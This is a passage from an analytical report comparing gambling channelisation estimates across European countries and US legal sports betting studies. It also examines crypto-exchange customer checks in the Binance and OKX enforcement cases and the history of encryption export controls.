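The other Swedish method uses web traffic. Spelinspektionen has identified 2,186 gambling sites without a Swedish licence, and it uses commercial estimates of how many visits they get from Sweden. Licensed sites received 73% of visits in 2025. To estimate revenue from visits, the regulator assumed that an unlicensed site earns as much per visit as a licensed one. It also adjusted for licensed firms' apps, which bring in 38% of their revenue but don't appear in the visit counts. This gave licensed firms an estimated 78% of revenue.

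The published 84% is the average of 89% and 78%. Licensed firms in the competitive market earned 18.7 billion kronor in 2025, so a rate of 89% implies unlicensed revenue of 2.3 billion kronor, while a rate of 78% implies more than twice as much, 5.3 billion. Both figures for traffic leave out sites where people bet with "skins", decorative items from computer games that players can sell for money. Including those sites would cut the licensed share of visits from 73% to 61%.

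Swedish companies have produced lower estimates with similar methods. Spelinspektionen's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) explains why. BOS, a trade association, asked players whether their site had a licence and counted "I don't know" as a no, which lowered many of its rates by around ten percentage points. ATG, a betting company, assumed that a visit to an unlicensed site brings in 10 to 20 times as much money as a visit to a licensed one. With the 2025 traffic, that assumption would reduce the rate from 78% to between 15% and 26%. The regulator found no support for it, although nobody knows the true ratio. Licensed firms benefit from low estimates, which help them argue for lighter rules and tougher action against unlicensed rivals, while a regulator benefits from high ones because people judge its work by the rate.

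Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, rejects spending surveys because it thinks people remember their gambling too poorly. It would rather estimate losses from the time people spend on illegal sites, but that requires a rate of loss per minute, which it has to take from licensed sites. Players there lost 32 pence a minute on online slots in 2018–19 and 24 pence in March 2025, but £1.12 a minute on casino games in 2018–19. The estimate depends heavily on which games the Commission assumes people play, and it had no usable rate for betting. In November 2025 it declined to publish any estimate of the illegal market's size.

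The Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, estimates illegal gambling revenue from how often people search for illegal operators on Google. By this measure, the illegal market at one point appeared to quadruple within a few months and then halve. The regulator traced the swings to three operators, suspected them of manipulating the figures and removed them from the data, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026).

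Estimates of Europe's illegal online gambling market differ nearly eightfold because researchers have so many choices to make. *Two Black-Market Studies Land in a Day* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Euromat, a trade body, put the market at €12 billion. *A Report for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a study for a campaign group put unregulated revenue in the European Union alone at €91.6 billion, or 72% of the online market.

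### Four countries compared

| | Main licence conditions | Licensed share | Trend | Who paid for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Self-exclusion register, duty of care towards customers | 84% of revenue (2025) | 86% in 2023, 85% in 2024 | Regulator |
| Germany | Monthly limit of €1,000 in principle, identity checks, few bets on events within a match | 77% of players' losses (2024) | Unlicensed revenue up 17% in a year | Regulator |
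| Netherlands | Monthly net deposits of €300 (ages 18 to 23) or €700 per account, self-exclusion register | 53% of revenue, 91% or 95% of players (late 2025) | Revenue share was 56% six months earlier | Regulator |
| Britain | Self-exclusion register, no credit cards or cryptocurrency | 92% of betting (2025) | 97% in 2019 | Unclear |

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the countries, because the result depends on the measure. Sweden is about thirty percentage points ahead of the Netherlands by revenue, but the two are roughly level by players. In the competitive market, 94% of Swedish players used licensed firms, compared with 91% or 95% of Dutch players, depending on how one counts people who use both licensed and unlicensed sites.

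The Dutch figures are also hard to reconcile. Licensed firms earned €602 million in the second half of 2025, so a licensed share of 53% implies illegal revenue of about €534 million. Yet the regulator's panel, which tracks some 300 online players through software on their devices, suggests that only around 50,000 people a month played illegally. Each would then have lost about €1,780 a month, nearly nine times as much as people who played on licensed sites. The regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, takes this as a sign that illegal players lose considerably more. That may be true, but the panel can contain only a few dozen illegal players, and the search method could easily overstate illegal revenue.

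Germany's channelisation rate, the share of online gambling losses that goes to licensed sites, is based entirely on players' memories. FocusGN's *German gambling regulator shines light on growing black market in new report* describes a survey in which the Blockchain Research Lab asked 2,000 online gamblers which sites they used and how much they lost. Unlicensed sites accounted for 22.97% of the losses, which gives a channelisation rate of 77.03%, though two decimal places are far too many for this kind of data. The researchers put unlicensed revenue at €547 million in 2024, up from €466 million the year before. People who used only licensed sites reported staking an average of €1,243 a month, which is more than the standard limit. Some have permission to exceed it, and others may have counted winnings that they staked again, but some probably misremembered. The regulator said the result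 confirmed its earlier assumptions, though it also called the figures indicative.

In Britain, the industry and the regulator disagree about the trend in illegal gambling. H2 Gambling Capital, a research firm whose data the Swedish regulator no longer uses, estimated that offshore operators' revenue rose from about £200 million in 2019 to £685 million in 2025. The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019* reported the estimate without naming a sponsor. The Betting and Gaming Council, the licensed firms' trade body, says people will stake £500 million illegally in one season of jump racing. Tupikova pointed out in *BGC Black Market Jump Racing Estimate Comes Without a Method* (2026) that the council did not explain how it reached that figure. The council also warned of £1 billion a season in illegal bets on Premier League football as gambling duty reached 40%,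 according to Tupikova's *The BGC Puts £1bn on the Black Market* (2026).

The Gambling Commission's data on visits to illegal sites, by contrast, show no persistent growth. Both sides could be right, since people may be spending more per visit. Virtual private networks (VPNs) could also be hiding some growth, because they make British players appear to be in another country, which removes their visits from the British figures. The Commission adjusts for this, but it bases the adjustment on small surveys, and it noticed a change in VPN downloads in 2025. Illegal operators can also take more money without gaining market share when the licensed market grows, and *Gambling Commission* (2026), a news article, reported that licensed online casinos' revenue rose by £736 million.

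### Why players leave

Many users of unlicensed sites cannot play on licensed ones because they have asked to be excluded. Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain keep national registers for people who want to stop gambling, and licensed firms must turn them away. In August 2025, the three most common searches on the Gambling Commission's list were all for casinos "not on Gamstop", the British register, and together they were made about 15,000 times. The most common search for cryptocurrency casinos was made 1,220 times.

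Licensed firms often blame affordability checks, which require customers to show they can afford their losses, for driving players to unlicensed sites. The search data give this little support. The Commission's supplier had no figures for phrases such as "no affordability checks casino", which suggests that few people search for them. But players who dislike the checks may find unlicensed sites through friends or social media.

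Self-exclusion was also the most common specific reason in the Swedish survey, but it made up only 13% of 53 answers, or about seven. Better chances of winning and games that Swedish sites don't offer made up 11% each, better bonuses 9%, reaching a limit 8% and avoiding identification 6%. The most common answer overall, at 23%, was no particular reason. In a similar survey a year earlier, better odds ranked above self-exclusion, so the order means little.

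Higher taxes can push players to unlicensed sites, because a licensed firm that pays more tax may offer worse odds or smaller bonuses. The Netherlands raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in 2025 and to 37.8% in 2026. The government wanted an extra €108 million in the first year and got about €2 million, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written with the finance ministry. However, the channelisation rate was already falling before the first increase, and new deposit limits had taken effect three months earlier. The regulator could not separate the effects of the tax and the limits.

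Few players leave the licensed market completely. In a British survey of 2,046 online gamblers, the Gambling Commission found that 74% of those who used illegal sites had spent more on licensed ones in the previous four weeks. In its later study of bank records, 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal operators also used licensed firms (*UKGC Study*, 2026).

That study also found that 45% of these people scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index questionnaire, a score that indicates serious problems. Among Dutch online players in general, 9% score that high. The British study covered only people who agreed to share their bank data, and the two countries differ, but the gap is very wide. The players who most need the protections seem to be the most likely to bypass them.

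### The price of stricter conditions

The Netherlands tightened its conditions for licensed gambling in October 2024, introducing deposit limits that players could exceed only by proving they could afford to. Average monthly losses per player at licensed sites fell from €160 in the first half of 2024 to €117 in the first half of 2025. Licensed firms' revenue fell from €697 million in the second half of 2024, according to Kansspelautoriteit's previous monitor, to €600 million in the first half of 2025.

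Dutch players also got round the limits inside the licensed market. The limits apply to each account, and the average player used 3.2 licensed sites in late 2025, up from 2.8 in late 2024. Average losses gradually rose again to €124. The licensed share of revenue kept falling slowly, but nobody knows how many of the players who went elsewhere did so because of the limits. There is also no clear evidence yet that fewer players are addicted. The proportion of online players at high risk was 9% in spring 2025, the same as a year before.

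Dutch account data are also relevant to the claim that Indian gaming companies depend on a few heavy losers. Accounts that lost more than €1,000 in a month made up 0.6% of the total but produced 15% of licensed revenue. That share has been falling since the limits came in. Most revenue came from the 36% of accounts that lost between €100 and €1,000. Limits on the heaviest losers therefore need not destroy a licensed firm's business. However, a person with several accounts can lose much more than any one account shows.

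The invented market gives an idea of how much leakage a stricter rule can afford. It had 90 supervised units and 10 unsupervised ones. Suppose a supervised unit does half as much harm as an unsupervised one, so that total harm is 55*u*. A new limit cuts the harm from each supervised unit by a fifth, to 0.4*u*, but *k* units move to unlicensed sites. Total harm is then

0.4*u* × (90 − *k*) + *u* × (10 + *k*) = 46*u* + 0.6*ku*,

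which is less than 55*u* as long as *k* is below 15. Channelisation could fall from 90% to almost 75% and the stricter rule would still reduce harm.

A new limit backfires after far fewer departures if the regulator already supervises well. If a supervised unit does only a tenth of the harm of an unsupervised one, and a new limit again cuts this by a fifth, the limit backfires once two units leave. This calculation assumes that the people who leave are average players. It would take fewer departures if they are mostly heavy gamblers, as the British bank data suggest, and more if some stop gambling instead of moving.

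How many players leave depends partly on how easily they can find an unlicensed site. Britain's regulator increased its disruption of illegal sites tenfold after April 2024, according to the Gambling Commission's *New research on consumer behaviours in the illegal gambling market* (2025). But banning a company abroad often has little effect. In Sweden, 10% of visits in the traffic data went to companies that the regulator had already banned from serving Swedes. The Dutch regulator's chairman has said that fines on illegal operators are hardly ever collected, as Tupikova reported in *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google* (2026).

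### Legal sports betting in the United States

Channelisation rates cannot show whether legalisation creates new gamblers, but American states provide a better test. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from authorising sports betting. States then legalised it at different times, so researchers can compare changes in states that had legalised it with changes in those that had not.

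Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, applied this method to the bank and card transactions of about 230,000 households. After a state legalised online betting, more people bet, and they bet more often as time went on. Households did not cut back on other gambling or on ordinary spending, but their net investment in assets such as shares fell by about 14%. They invested about two dollars less for every dollar they put into betting, which is more than a switch from investing to betting can explain alone, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Credit-card debt and overdrafts rose among households that were already short of money.

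If bettors had only moved from illegal bookmakers to licensed apps, their investments should have changed little. Their investments fell, which suggests that much of the licensed betting was new. Bank records can't confirm this, because they would not identify cash bets with a local bookmaker or some payments to offshore sites.

*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) uses credit records to measure the effects of legalisation. Average credit scores fell by only about 0.3% in states that legalised sports betting, and by more where people could bet online. But online betting raised bankruptcies by 25% to 30% and the amount of debt sent to collectors by about 8%. Bankruptcy is rare, so the absolute increase is small. If two adults in every 1,000 go bankrupt each year, a 25% rise means one more bankruptcy for every 2,000 adults. A small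 fall in average scores alongside a large percentage rise in bankruptcies would be expected if a minority of bettors suffer most of the harm.

Both studies are weaker because states chose when to legalise, and many did so around the Covid pandemic, when relief payments and closures also affected household finances. Comparing states removes the effects of shocks that hit the whole country equally, but not of those that hit the legalising states harder. However, the studies use different data and reach similar conclusions, which makes a coincidence less likely.

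*Growing Health Concern Regarding Gambling Addiction in the Age of Sportsbooks* (Yeola et al., 2025) reports that legal sports wagers grew from $4.9 billion in 2017 to $121.1 billion in 2023, when 94% of the total was placed online. Internet searches for help with gambling addiction rose by 23% after the court's ruling. Some of that increase could have come from people who already needed help and searched for it after seeing helpline numbers in betting advertisements.

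American licences are also less strict than European ones. Most states require betting firms to offer deposit limits but let customers decide whether to use them. The American results are therefore evidence about permissive licensing, and a licensing system with Dutch or German limits might have done less damage.

### Channelisation and containment

The American channelisation rate, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, almost certainly rose after 2018. Legal wagers grew about 25-fold, and illegal betting would have had to grow just as fast to keep the rate from rising. Yet household finances got worse. In the Netherlands, the rate fell while licensed players' average losses dropped by roughly a quarter. A policy can therefore move the rate in one direction and people's welfare in the other.

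A high rate means that an authority can supervise most of the market, which a ban cannot achieve. Sweden's figure of 84% is rough, but it is good evidence that the regulator there can do so. It is not evidence that Swedes gamble less or come to less harm than they would under a ban. To find out, the regulator would need to track how much the whole population loses and how many people have serious gambling problems, whichever sites they use.

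## Do customer checks stop the people they are meant to stop?

Sweden's regulator can supervise most of the country's online gambling, but supervision helps only if licensed firms find and turn away the customers who do harm. Cryptocurrency exchanges are a hard test of this, because money launderers, extortionists and sanctioned governments have strong reasons to get past an exchange's checks. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so outsiders can later see some of what the exchanges missed.

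### From a name to a report

An exchange's know-your-customer duties begin before a customer trades and last as long as the account is open.

1. **Identify.** The customer gives a name, date of birth and address.
2. **Verify.** The exchange compares these with a passport or another document, and often with a live picture of the customer's face.
3. **Find the real owner.** If the customer is a company, the exchange finds out who owns or controls it.
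4. **Screen.** The exchange looks for the customer and the owners on sanctions lists, some of which now include wallet addresses.
5. **Monitor.** Software follows the account for transfers that don't fit the customer's business, or coins from addresses linked to crime.
6. **Report.** In the United States, an exchange must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting them.

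Each step depends on the ones before it. In March 2019, a contractor warned the exchange Binance that it could not screen customers who had given only an email address. The warning appears in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), a settlement with the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports. Someone who uses another person's identity can pass the first four steps, and then only monitoring is likely to expose them. Verification is also getting harder, and FATF now urges supervisors to consider whether exchanges can detect deepfakes and invented identities.

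### The Travel Rule

When coins move between exchanges, the first exchange knows the sender and the second knows the recipient, but the ledger shows only wallet addresses. Under the Travel Rule, if Ana sends $5,000 in bitcoin from her exchange to Ben's account at another, her exchange must immediately send identifying details of both people to Ben's exchange through a separate secure channel. Both exchanges can then screen both people, and the police can get the two names from either one.

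Legislatures have adopted the rule faster than regulators have enforced it. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed the necessary law, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other action against an exchange over it. The European Union's rule covers transfers of any size between exchanges, while the American one starts at $3,000. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to lower that threshold for payments that cross American borders, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

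The rule works fully only if both exchanges follow it. If compliant exchanges handle 80% of transfers at each end, and customers pair up at random, both ends comply in 64% of transfers (0.8 × 0.8). Criminals don't choose exchanges at random, so both ends probably comply in a smaller share of their transfers.

### Three ways to license an exchange

New York, Japan and the European Union all require exchanges to get permission before serving customers, but their rules differ on how firms enter and leave the market and who polices them.

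| | Entry | Exit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's BitLicense (2015) | State licence, with background checks on owners and managers | Some exchanges, including Kraken, left the state instead of applying | State regulator can fine firms and revoke licences |
| Japan's registration system (2017) | National registration; existing firms could operate while they waited | Most waiting firms withdrew after a large theft in 2018 | National regulator inspects firms and can suspend their business |
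| EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (exchanges covered since December 2024) | Authorisation from one member state, valid in all 27 | Existing firms without authorisation had to stop by July 2026 | Mainly the authority that authorised the firm |

New York's licence is hard to get, but having one did not guarantee good checks afterwards. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, received its BitLicense in 2017. By late 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts from its monitoring software. In January 2023 it agreed to pay the state $50 million and spend another $50 million on compliance.

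Japan's experience shows the risk of letting firms operate before they are registered. Coincheck was still waiting for registration when thieves stole about $530 million in coins from it in January 2018. The regulator then inspected exchanges across the industry and ordered several to suspend business. The EU took a similar risk by giving existing firms up to 18 months to obtain authorisation. That period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge how well the European system catches offenders. Authorisation also doesn't prove that a firm has a clean record. Malta authorised OKX, another of the largest exchanges, in January 2025, a month before OKX pleaded guilty to a crime in New York.

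### What Binance and OKX did not check

Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to American charges in November 2023. Binance and OKX had both served Americans for years without registering with FinCEN. Binance admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. The details for OKX come from the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Aux Cayes Fintech Co. Ltd*.

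| | Binance | OKX |
|---|---|---|
| New customers could trade without identity checks | July 2017 to August 2021 | 2017 to November 2022 |
| Existing customers could still do so | Until May 2022 | Until at least early 2023 |
| Customers trading through brokers | No review of brokers' own checks until 2022 | Could stay anonymous until about early 2024 |
| Monitoring and reporting | No suspicious activity reports from 2017 to July 2023 | Inadequate monitoring until about May 2023 |
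| Suspicious activity | Well over 100,000 unreported transactions | More than $5 billion |
| Penalties | $4.3 billion | More than $500 million |

Binance's customers could open an account with an email address and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. One service that mixed people's coins to hide their origin moved over $40 million through such accounts, in amounts at or just below the limit. In August 2018 a contractor told Binance that a hacking group seemed to be doing much the same, but Binance kept opening these accounts for another three years. Garantex, a Russian exchange that the United States later sanctioned, also traded through Binance for almost three years without Binance reporting anything suspicious.

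Binance and OKX both officially excluded Americans. These private bans failed partly because the companies had not established who their customers were. FinCEN found that Binance had more than a million American users on its main site, and that its staff helped the most valuable ones replace paperwork that revealed their nationality. Binance's chief compliance officer wrote, "On the surface we cannot be seen to have US users." At OKX, an employee advised a prospective American customer to enter a false nationality, which OKX did not verify at the time.

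Binance had a strong financial reason not to look closely at its customers. American users at times provided 15% to 20% of its transaction fees, and a single American customer accounted for 12% of all trading in October 2020. In 2018 Binance's senior managers were presented with a plan for a separate American company that would "accept nominal fines in exchange for enforcement forbearance". They rejected the plan in a message to its author, but FinCEN concluded that the American exchange they launched a year later served much the same purpose. In terms of the condition *p* × *V* > *G*, the plan's author expected the penalty to be smaller than the gain.

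A third large exchange, KuCoin, also pleaded guilty and agreed to pay nearly $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*. The three cases are good evidence that exchanges will skip checks when they expect to get away with it. But we can learn much less from them about how well the checks work when an exchange carries them out.

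### What the penalties changed

Binance began demanding identification from new customers two years before its guilty plea, and OKX more than two years before its own, so the pleas did not prompt these changes, though the investigations may have. Binance did agree in its settlement to close anonymous sub-accounts, stop trading monero (a currency designed to hide who pays whom) and search old transactions for suspicious ones to report. It also accepted an independent monitor for five years, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *Treasury Department Announces Largest Settlement in History and Severe Penalties Against Binance*. DL News reported that the monitor could demand virtually any document and question every employee about compliance.

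It is disputed whether Binance now acts on what its checks reveal. *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions* (McKay, 2026) describes newspaper reports that Binance fired or suspended at least four of its own investigators who had raised concerns about $1.7 billion in payments to wallets allegedly tied to Iranian-backed groups. Binance says the departures had nothing to do with the inquiry and has sued the *Wall Street Journal* for defamation. If the reports are right, Binance's monitoring detected the suspicious payments, but its managers did not want to hear about them.

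The Justice Department is reviewing whether Binance has kept to the settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). It has not charged the company or any employee in the current investigation. In another case, Binance dismissed an executive in Latin America over transfers involving accounts linked to drug trafficking and reported its findings to the department. Binance had known about some of the transactions earlier, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026), which relayed a *New York Times* investigation.

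It is hard to judge how much the case deterred other firms. The fine was very large, but Binance is still the largest exchange, trading $11.4 trillion in the first half of 2026. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, and the company has reportedly lobbied to end the monitoring early. A competitor deciding whether to spend money on compliance could reasonably conclude that a firm can survive getting caught.

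### How much illicit money there is

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* that illicit wallets received $158 billion in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure was 1.2% of the activity TRM could attribute to known services and wallets. Chainalysis put the 2025 total at at least $154 billion, according to Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*.

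Both companies count only addresses they have already linked to crime, so their estimates tend to rise as investigators identify more. Chainalysis first put the 2023 total at $24.2 billion and raised it to $46.1 billion a year later, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). It has since raised its 2024 figure from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. If the 2025 estimate also rose by 40% to 90%, it would reach $215 billion to $293 billion. The increase could be smaller this time because much of the 2025 total went to large sanctioned organisations that analysts had already identified.

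The totals also include money that may not come from crime in the usual sense. A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble, accounts for $72 billion of TRM Labs' figure. Sanctions cover the coin, but TRM Labs says not all its use is sanctions evasion. Without A7A5, the total would be about $86 billion, still a third more than in 2024.

The most useful number for judging customer checks would be the share of illicit money that passes through licensed exchanges, but neither company's headline estimate includes it. TRM Labs reports that illicit wallets received the equivalent of 2.7% of the money leaving exchanges and similar firms. That is a ratio of two totals, though, and much of the illicit money may never have passed through an exchange.

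The licensed share is hard to estimate for three reasons. Coins can pass through several private wallets on the way to an exchange, so the answer depends on how far back analysts look. TRM Labs also leaves out the proceeds of crimes paid for in ordinary money, such as drug sales for cash, that are later converted into cryptocurrency. This money usually enters through exchanges and payment firms, so the estimate omits many of the customers that identity checks should catch. Finally, an exchange can hold a licence in one country while serving another illegally, which makes "licensed" hard to define.

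### Where there is no firm to do the checking

Anyone can hold cryptocurrency without an exchange. A self-held wallet is a program that stores the secret keys needed to spend coins, and its owner can send coins directly to another wallet. The ledger records the transfer, but no company is involved, so nobody has a duty to ask for a name or file a report. In FATF's survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated direct transfers considered them high risk. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected data on how common they are.

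People can also trade without handing their coins to a company, by using a decentralised exchange. A program on the ledger swaps one coin for another, often from a pool that other users have funded. Some of these services are controlled by people who can change the program or collect fees, and FATF's standards apply to them, but those people are hard to find. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified any service covered by the standards, and only two had licensed or registered any. FATF accepts that its standards cannot readily apply to a service that nobody controls.

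Sanctions face the same difficulty. The United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' coins, but an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that its unchangeable code was not property that the Treasury could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

A licensed exchange can still examine coins that arrive from a private wallet and refuse those with a suspicious history. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them in any wallet, including a self-held one. One issuer froze $29 million belonging to a Cambodian financial conglomerate that American authorities accuse of laundering at least $4 billion. The conglomerate responded by launching its own stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze, but the new coin protects it only as long as other people will accept it.

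### Better at tracing than at stopping

Customer checks are most useful after a crime. Investigators can follow stolen coins along the ledger, but they need an exchange's records to connect an address to a person, and the exchange can hold the coins while a court decides who owns them. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reported that the FBI has since seized more than $1.2 billion of it. That is about a fifth, which is high for a theft blamed on a foreign state. It is unclear how much customer checks helped, since investigators can trace coins and have them frozen without knowing who holds them.

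Identity records are also of little use to the police if an exchange is slow to share them. Until at least August 2021, Binance required American investigators to promise to cover its legal costs before it would hand over information. PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the exchange had changed its rules on cooperation again, to the frustration of police.

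The checks probably deter casual offenders too, because they raise the cost of a crime. A $300 false identity would not be worth buying to hide $200, but it would be a trivial expense for somebody hiding $20 million. Researchers could test this with Binance's records, which would show how many email-only customers completed the checks once the company demanded them. The ledger would show where the others sent their coins.

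Better-prepared offenders seem to move elsewhere. TRM Labs found that flows between centralised exchanges and sanctioned parties fell by nearly 30% from 2024 to 2025, while sanctioned parties' flows through decentralised services and services with weak or no identity checks rose by more than 200%. The rise was smaller in dollars than the fall, giving a leakage rate below 100%, only if the exchanges had handled more than about seven times as much of this business as the other services in 2024. TRM Labs did not publish the two amounts alongside the percentages.

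Even with those amounts, the rate would be a rough estimate. New sanctions brought more organisations into the count, which would have raised the figures even if behaviour had not changed. Some sanctioned users may also have stayed on the exchanges and hidden behind intermediate wallets, in which case the true fall was smaller than 30%.

Chainalysis found a similar shift among scammers. According to Asia Times, Chinese-language laundering networks now handle more than 10% of the money stolen in long-running investment scams, while the use of centralised exchanges has steadily declined, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reported that these networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, out of an estimated total of $82 billion. Driving criminals to professional launderers makes crime less profitable, because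 the launderers take a cut, but it also hides the money from the firms that are supposed to report it.

### Excluded customers and stolen identities

Much of the burden of the checks falls on honest customers. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and an exchange that follows the rules has to turn most of them away. Many are poor people in countries with weak banks, where cheap payments from relatives abroad would be especially useful. Licensing can also exclude people who have the right documents. When Kraken left New York in 2015, all its customers there lost access. Accounts with low limits and lighter checks would let more people in. Binance defended its email-only accounts in similar terms, as a response proportionate to risk, but those accounts allowed withdrawals of $130,000 a day, far more than most poor families need.

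The checks also create a store of passports and home addresses that is worth stealing. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers overseas to copy the records of almost 70,000 customers. The stolen data included account balances, transaction histories and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their coins, and the company expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and refunds. Names, faces and dates of birth are harder to replace than stolen coins, which an exchange can replace, as Binance did after the 2026 theft. Criminals can also use the stolen documents to open accounts elsewhere, so a leak at one exchange weakens the checks at others.

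## Can a technology that is only information be controlled?

Unlike a cryptocurrency exchange, a free encryption program has no company that could check its users. The United States nevertheless licensed exports of encryption for decades, France came close to banning its private use, and the Clinton administration tried to make government access a condition of strong encryption. By 2000 governments had largely abandoned all three policies. But the American controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, and some governments are again demanding access to encrypted data.

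### Why key length matters

An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Each bit of the key is 0 or 1, so a key *n* bits long has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows the method can try every value until the message becomes readable.

In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table compares it with an imaginary machine that tests a trillion a second.

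| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all, 1996 machine | Time at a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

Even a billion of the faster machines would need 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user. A competent programmer could often make a weak product strong with small changes to the code, because the key length officials were trying to control was just a number in the program.

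### Licences for strong encryption

American law classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, found that the controls were meant mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government examine new products, which companies had to describe to get permission to export them.

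Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's looser rules. To qualify, a company had to encrypt a test message with a key from the State Department and send back the result. Stronger products generally needed a State Department licence, which banks and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get for their own use. The Council's committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

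The Commerce Department had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad, and it had to decide within 120 days. The State Department could ignore foreign products and had no deadline.

A munitions licence also required the exporter's contract to bind the foreign buyer to the approved uses and any limits on resale. Officials could apply this requirement to a cipher machine about as well as to a rifle, but a disk of encryption software looks like any other disk. The Council noted that the hostile governments American intelligence most wanted to overhear were also the most likely to pirate software.

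The best-known program to escape the controls was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released free in 1991. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that Zimmermann worked faster because of a Senate proposal that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. The proposal therefore helped speed up the release of a program that made encryption harder to control. PGP quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

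Officials also treated code on paper differently from code on disk. By 1994 a textbook called *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, had sold about 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export the same code on a diskette, the State Department classed the diskette as a defence article, even though a foreign reader could buy the book and type in the code. Karn sued, as did Bernstein, whose case depended on whether code is speech.

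### Permission in return for access

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a government-designed encryption chip for telephones. It used encryption much stronger than 40 bits, but federal agencies would keep the keys needed to decrypt each chip's calls and release them to investigators who had a court order. This arrangement is called *key escrow*.

Clipper was voluntary, so a criminal could use PGP instead. The FBI had seen this problem in 1992, when it argued for prohibiting encryption that the authorities could not decrypt. Key escrow could work against careful criminals only if the government also banned the alternatives, and nobody had a good way to remove PGP from the world's computers. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also showed that a technical flaw in the chip let users forge the data investigators needed to identify the right key, and so keep the strong encryption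 while denying the government access.

The administration then tried to make escrow attractive to exporters. In 1995 it proposed loosening export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided an approved body held the means to decrypt messages. American companies replied that foreign customers would not buy products if the US government could read their messages.

Jarvis and Martin think this commercial argument did the most to end the policy. They asked 55 people for interviews and about a dozen agreed, some of them former officials still bound by secrecy rules. The interviews were held in 2021, more than two decades after the events, and participants may have wanted to defend their own roles. Lawsuits, opposition in Congress and free software also put pressure on the administration, so it is hard to say which of these pressures was decisive. But the companies' objection does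 explain why a government that could tolerate privacy activists' criticism eventually gave up a policy it had defended for years.

### France's near-ban

France went further than the United States by restricting encryption at home. Under a 1990 law, anyone who wanted to use encryption to keep messages secret had to get authorisation first. The authorities seldom gave it for strong products outside fields such as banking, so for most people the law worked as a ban. In 1996 the legislature introduced a French version of key escrow, which allowed people to use strong encryption without individual permission if an approved third party held their keys.

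In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that France would change its encryption policy. He said the law severely restricted encryption without helping the authorities to fight criminals who used it. In March the government raised the maximum key length that people could use without restriction from 40 bits to 128, and a 2004 law removed all restrictions on the use of encryption.

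The French case is weak evidence about how much a ban reduces use, because there are no reliable figures on how many people encrypted messages illegally. Police could not easily count them, since an encryption program leaves no trace comparable to a mining farm's electricity bill. Jospin's explanation is still informative, because his government had access to police and intelligence advice and an interest in keeping its powers, yet concluded that the restrictions mostly affected law-abiding users.

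### Counting foreign products

American companies argued that export controls were useless because customers could buy encryption elsewhere. Researchers tried to test this by counting products.

| Survey | Products worldwide | Products from outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, March 1996 | 1,181 | Not given in that count |
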